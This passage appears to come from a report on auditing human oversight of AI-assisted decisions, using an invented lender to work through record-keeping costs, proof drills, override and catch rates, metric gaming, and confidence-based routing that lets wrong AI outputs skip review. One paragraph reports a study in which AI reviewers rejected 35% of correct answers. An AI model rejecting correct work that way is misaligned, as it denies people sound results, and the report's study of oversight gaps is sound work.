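| 1% | 100 | £36,000 | £6,667 | 2 years |
| 2% | 200 | £72,000 | £6,667 | 11 months |

At 18 or fewer cases a year, capture costs more to run than reconstruction, so the organisation would never recover what it spent on capture. This is a good reason not to require a full record for meeting summaries.

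These figures favour capture in one respect, because they assume that answering questions from the saved file takes no staff time. If somebody needs an hour to read each questioned file and write a reply, the yearly saving falls to £23,333 and the payback period is 2.6 years. Another £10,000 a year for maintenance would extend it to four and a half years.

They also understate what reconstruction can cost. Six hours may be enough for two emails and a couple of interviews, but not for a serious dispute. An inquiry with as many documents and interviews as the one in Birmingham would take 130 hours and cost £7,800, assuming 15 minutes for each of 200 documents and four hours of staff time for each of 20 interviews. That is more than it costs to run the capture system for a year, and the organisation might still have to record the most important entry as "unknown".

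Even a lender with few complaints may therefore want capture. At 10 questioned cases a year, the system would cost about £75,000 more than reconstruction over five years, including the £60,000 to build it. That would be worth paying if the evidence saved the lender from losing one claim of that size in those five years, which is plausible for loans of £400,000 but probably not for supplier invoices.

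### A mixed design

| | Capture | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the evidence | Made during the review | Partly from the time, partly much later |
| Best at | Drafts, changes, sources and times | Conversations, motives and context |
| Reasons | One version, fixed before the outcome is known | Fuller, but open to hindsight |
| Other people's accounts | Only if they use the system | Anyone willing to talk |
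| What it misses | Work outside the system and questions that nobody foresaw | Whatever people forgot, deleted or never wrote down |
| Typical false impression | A careless review looks orderly | A late account looks like an early one |
| Cost | A little on every decision | A lot on each questioned decision |

The two methods work best together. The lender can capture whatever the decision's level of record requires and, if someone complains, interview the people involved within a few weeks, while they still remember some of the work.

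Reviewers can make those interviews easier by briefly noting anything important that happens outside the system. A note such as "Called borrower 10:40, confirmed acquisition" takes about ten seconds to type. Anyone who takes notes on paper can add a photo of the page to the file before throwing the page away.

Suppose the invented organisation asks for reasons in only a fifth of its decisions, at 40 seconds each, and then spends two hours instead of six on each of the 100 questioned cases. Recording the reasons would cost £1,333 a year and the investigations £12,000. The total of £13,333 is £22,667 less than the cost of reconstruction alone, so the system would pay for itself in a little over two and a half years.

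In the invented loan case, the investigator would then start with the AI's memo, the 12 changed words, both sets of accounts and the reviewer's reason. They would still have to ask what the borrower said in the nine-minute call and whether the manager had pressured the reviewer. They would add their notes of the answers to the file as a separate entry, dated the day they wrote them.

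## Testing whether the records show real challenge

An internal auditor may receive thousands of stored reviews that nobody has tried to use. The quickest way to test them is to pick one past decision and reconstruct it from its file alone. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposed this exercise, which he calls a proof drill, in The Regulatory Review in March 2026. People from several departments gather the timestamped records and approvals for one recent case into a small packet that an independent reviewer must be able to follow from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests allowing 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, adjusted for the risk. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse for attacks because a written plan doesn't show that anyone can carry it out.

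The packet has to meet four requirements. In this invented drill, the auditor applies them to the loan refusal:

| Requirement | What the packet must contain | In the invented loan case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The input, the AI's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times | The application, the AI's memo, the 12 changed words and the refusal letter | Complete |
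| System in force | The model version, its instructions and main settings, and approval of any important changes to them | The model version and the prompt | Nobody recorded who approved the latest change to the prompt |
| Chain of reliance | The information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from | Both sets of accounts | Complete |
| Accountability and learning | The person responsible, the checks made, monitoring figures for the period, and the reasons for later changes | The reviewer's name and the sources they opened | No monitoring figures, and no sign that anyone looked into how the AI selects accounts |

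The lender fails on two counts, although its reviewer did everything right. Bouzoukas treats such gaps as weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. Someone takes responsibility for fixing each gap, and the organisation then runs another drill. The new drill should use a different case, because otherwise the team could fix the gaps in one file and leave the rest.

The auditor should choose the cases at random and run more than one drill. If a fifth of the lender's files have a serious gap, the auditor has a 20% chance of finding one with a single drill, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

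Random selection requires a list of AI-assisted decisions, which some organisations don't have. According to the US Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the department had no way to identify notes generated with the two general-purpose AI chat tools its clinicians use, so it couldn't readily investigate safety incidents or spot patterns.

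A reviewer who signs without reading can still leave a packet that meets all four requirements. For each packet, the auditor should ask what would be missing if nobody had checked the draft. In the loan case, it would be the corrected cash figure and the link to the newer accounts. If the auditor can't name anything, the drill has shown that the packet was filed properly but not that anyone reviewed the draft.

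### What an override rate leaves out

The auditor needs many cases to judge the reviewers in general. The easiest figure to calculate from the logs is the override rate. Suppose the invented lender's reviewers handled 2,000 memos and replaced the AI's conclusion in 24 of them, so the rate of substituting overrides is 1.2%. The reviewers could be approving almost anything, or the AI could be almost always right. The override rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers notice.

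The auditor can settle the argument with an independent recheck. They draw 100 of the 2,000 AI drafts at random and ask experienced analysts from another team to work through the accounts again. The analysts find that 8 of the 100 drafts have the wrong conclusion.

Estimated number of wrong drafts = 2,000 × 8 ÷ 100 = 160

Highest possible catch rate = 24 ÷ 160 = 15%

This is an upper limit because some of the 24 overrides may have replaced a correct conclusion. If the analysts also recheck the overrides and find that 6 were mistakes, the estimated catch rate falls to 18 ÷ 160, or about 11%.

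For a sample of 100, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% for the AI's error rate, or 82 to 300 wrong drafts. The maximum catch rate is therefore between 8% (24 ÷ 300) and 29% (24 ÷ 82). Even at the top of that range, the reviewers missed about seven in ten wrong drafts. The auditor can report this without proving that a reviewer failed to read a particular memo.

The analysts must recheck the AI drafts, not the signed memos, because reviewers' corrections have removed errors from the memos. They shouldn't know what the reviewer decided, since they might defer to it. They also have to count only the kind of mistake that the lender counts as an override. If the lender counts only replaced conclusions, for example, a draft whose only mistake is a misspelt name doesn't belong among the 8.

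After the recheck, the auditor can look up how the reviewers handled the eight wrong drafts. If they corrected one, the catch rate is 12.5%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 2% to 47%. The other seven files are still worth reading closely, because they record which sources the reviewer opened and what the reviewer wrote before approving a wrong conclusion.

### When a low rate is right

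The same 24 overrides can be a poor result or an excellent one:

| Share of AI drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts among 2,000 | Most that 24 overrides could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | All of them |
| 4.1% | 82 | 29% |
| 8% | 160 | 15% |
| 15% | 300 | 8% |

If the AI is wrong in only 1% of drafts, the reviewers may have caught every error, but at least 4 of their 24 overrides must have replaced a correct conclusion.

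Establishing that the AI is this accurate takes a lot of work. If the analysts recheck 100 drafts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 3% (3 ÷ 100). At 3%, 60 drafts would be wrong, and the reviewers would have caught at most 40% of them. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 rechecks without an error, or 150 hours at half an hour each. Telling good reviewers from idle ones by rechecking therefore takes more work as the AI improves, and seeded errors become more useful.

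The result also depends on what the analysts count as wrong. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes from three AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. It found that changing only the review standard could move the share of notes flagged from 28% to 97%. If a stricter standard raised the number of wrong drafts at the lender from 8 to 20, the ceiling on the catch rate would fall from 15% to 6%. The analysts should write down their standard before they open the first draft, and the auditor should report it with the result.

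A high override rate isn't proof of skill either. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models reviewed answers. Models that reviewed their own work detected the most errors, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Human reviewers may behave differently. But if the lender's reviewers rejected 35% of its 1,840 correct memos, they would make 644 needless overrides, all of which would raise their override rate.

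People can also notice an error without changing anything. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, saw an AI's assessments, and could then revise their own ratings. Some of the AI's assessments contained planted errors. The experts revised 17% of their ratings where the AI was correct and 21% where it was wrong, so the revisions hardly distinguished the two. But when asked whether they agreed with the AI, they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct assessments. Revising one's own rating isn't the same as overriding an AI's memo, but the experiment gives auditors good reason to count queries, comments and referrals as well as edits.

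### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Software can search the logs for patterns that suggest careless review. Each pattern also has an innocent explanation, so the auditor should treat a match as a reason to examine the file, not as a finding.

| Pattern | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rationales | Reviewers paste in a stock phrase | The AI made the same mistake in many memos | Whether the linked source supports the phrase each time |
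| Approvals in bursts | Nobody read the memos | The reviewer read them earlier and approved them together | The total time each memo was open |
| Edits just above a required minimum | Reviewers pad the text to get past the block | The warning reminded reviewers of something they had left out | Whether the added words contain new facts |
| A reviewer who never disagrees | The reviewer approves everything | Easy cases, or luck | A recheck of that reviewer's approvals |
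| Overrides that a manager always reverses | The reviewer has no real authority | The reviewer keeps misreading a policy | Who was right in each case |

Chance leaves reviewers with no overrides more often than people tend to expect. Suppose ten equally careful reviewers each handle 200 of the 2,000 memos, and each memo has a 1.2% chance of an override. A particular reviewer has a 0.988 to the power of 200, or about 9%, chance of never overriding the AI. The chance that at least one of the ten never does is about 61%. An auditor who accused that person of rubber-stamping would probably be accusing someone as careful as their colleagues.

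Reversed overrides deserve attention even when they are rare, because other reviewers learn from them. If a reviewer objects to three loans and a manager approves all three, the rest of the team may stop objecting. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that where managers measure staff by how many cases they complete, overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career. The auditor can check whether reviewers who often disagree with the AI get worse appraisals than those who seldom do. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the AI, which is where most missed errors will be.

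A low number of complaints from borrowers would be weak evidence that the reviews are good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. It recommends combining figures with a close reading of individual cases. The lender could read ten files that triggered each warning sign and ten random files that triggered none. If the reviews in both groups look equally careless, the warning signs don't help identify careless reviews.

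### When a measure becomes a target

These figures become less reliable once people have a reason to improve them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the lender's board reads the auditor's report and demands an override rate of 3%, or 60 overrides in 2,000 memos. Reviewers who made 24 need another 36. They could look harder for errors, but relabeling wording changes as changed conclusions or refusing a few borderline loans would be quicker. The rate would reach 3%, but reviewers would have refused loans to some sound businesses.

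Setting a maximum override rate causes the opposite problem. CHAP, the proposed record format, includes a sample rule for promoting an AI system from trial to full use, which requires the override rate to stay below a set maximum. The rule is a sensible precaution because it also requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents and a person's approval. But a project team with a deadline could meet the override limit by giving the AI easy applications or discouraging reviewers from objecting. Shahid and colleagues warn that overrides aren't automatically correct, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed.

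At the same lender, the compliance department might want more overrides while the AI team wants fewer. The auditor should find out whose bonus or project depends on the override figure before relying on it.

Keeping the rules secret reduces gaming, but it also makes the system harder to understand. In Poland, a digital rights group obtained and published the questions and scoring rules that job centres used to profile unemployed people. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, this helped people understand the system, but also helped some of them game their results. The lender's reviewers don't need to know the exact number of seconds that triggers a query, or which drafts the auditor will recheck.

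A random recheck is the hardest of these measures for reviewers to game, because they can't choose the drafts or change them afterwards. It remains a good measure only if someone other than the reviewers' manager picks the sample and decides what counts as an error.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

So far, a person has reviewed every memo. Many organisations instead use rules to decide which AI outputs a person reviews, and even a perfect reviewer can't catch an error in an output they never see.

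Shahid and colleagues give an example of such rules, in which critical tasks and outputs with a confidence score below 0.70 get a full review. Outputs scoring from 0.70 up to 0.85 get a spot check, and the system skips or samples anything higher. Suppose the invented lender used these rules but forgot to mark large loans as critical. The £480,000 in the credit memo is a real figure from real accounts, so the AI might well give it a score of 0.95, and the memo could then go through without anyone looking at it.

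Confidence scores can also change with how an organisation sets up its AI. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight configurations, which differed in features such as the instructions, examples and answer format. Their accuracy against labels from human coders was almost the same, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But under a hypothetical rule that would send any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a reviewer, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

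The default configuration flagged 36.0% of outputs. The rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. A reviewer would therefore have seen about 239 of the roughly 365 labels that differed from the human coders' labels. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs, so a reviewer would have seen only about 6 of roughly 378 differing labels. An organisation using either configuration could truthfully state that people review the AI's uncertain outputs.

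The experiment is limited to one task and one model, which is now old, and the human coders may sometimes have been wrong. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so the figures show which labels they would have received, but not which ones they would have corrected. The software also took the score from a point in the output that could come before the final answer. This may explain why a low share was flagged when the model reasoned first, so the result doesn't establish that reasoning makes models overconfident. The original outputs can't be checked because Yorke lost them when the cloud environment that stored them was deleted.

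A simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, supports reviewing some unflagged cases too. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when the AI found every error it was capable of detecting, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 27. With weaker detection, the numbers were 17 and 25. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that 80% of flags are real errors. But the added review helped because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error, which only a review of unflagged cases can find, and this applies outside the simulation too.

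Review can also fail when too much is flagged. The Australian National Audit Office examined a health department's system for detecting fraudulent or incorrect claims by medical providers. The department stopped using its AI model after December 2025 because staff couldn't manually assess the potential cases as fast as the system produced them.

The lender should record the routing decision in each file, with the score, the rule and the version of the AI's configuration. The auditor should draw the recheck sample from all 2,000 drafts, including any that no person saw. Suppose 90 of the 160 wrong drafts skipped review. Reviewers who caught every wrong draft they were given would still have caught only 70 of the 160, or 44%, and retraining them wouldn't raise that share.

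Having the same AI do the recheck to save money would be a mistake. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations chose the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. The coders weren't necessarily right, but a recheck that relied on agreement between the configurations wouldn't have flagged any of those questions.

### What published audits have tested

According to Klokner's *AI in the Audit Room* (2026), most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Published audits that test how well people challenged AI-assisted work seem scarce. The closest examples mostly check whether there was a reviewer or whether the AI was accurate.

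The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, so that software doesn't decide them alone. The social network X (2025) published an audit of its compliance by the accounting firm BDO. The auditors asked about the process, inspected material from the complaint system, and concluded that a qualified member of staff had made each decision. That conclusion addresses the legal requirement, but the procedures they list for this duty don't include checking whether staff ever disagreed with the software, or whether they were right to agree.

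The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covered the province's purchase of AI scribes. In tests with simulated consultations, 12 of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended making users attest to their review, though a doctor could still attest without noticing the wrong drug.

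The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* came closer to a proper recheck, though software had decided these claims for benefits to veterans' families without a human reviewer. It found legal errors in at least 2% of the decisions and estimated the improper payments at $2.7 million. It also found that the department's quality checks were less rigorous for automated claims than for traditional ones. The department has since revised its checklist.

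To test human review in the same way, inspectors would have to check each sampled case twice, first as the AI drafted it and then as the reviewer signed it. At the invented lender, they might find 8 wrong conclusions in 100 drafts and 7 in the signed memos, if the reviewers corrected one and introduced no new errors. The lender would learn more about its reviewers from this comparison than from the 100 signatures.
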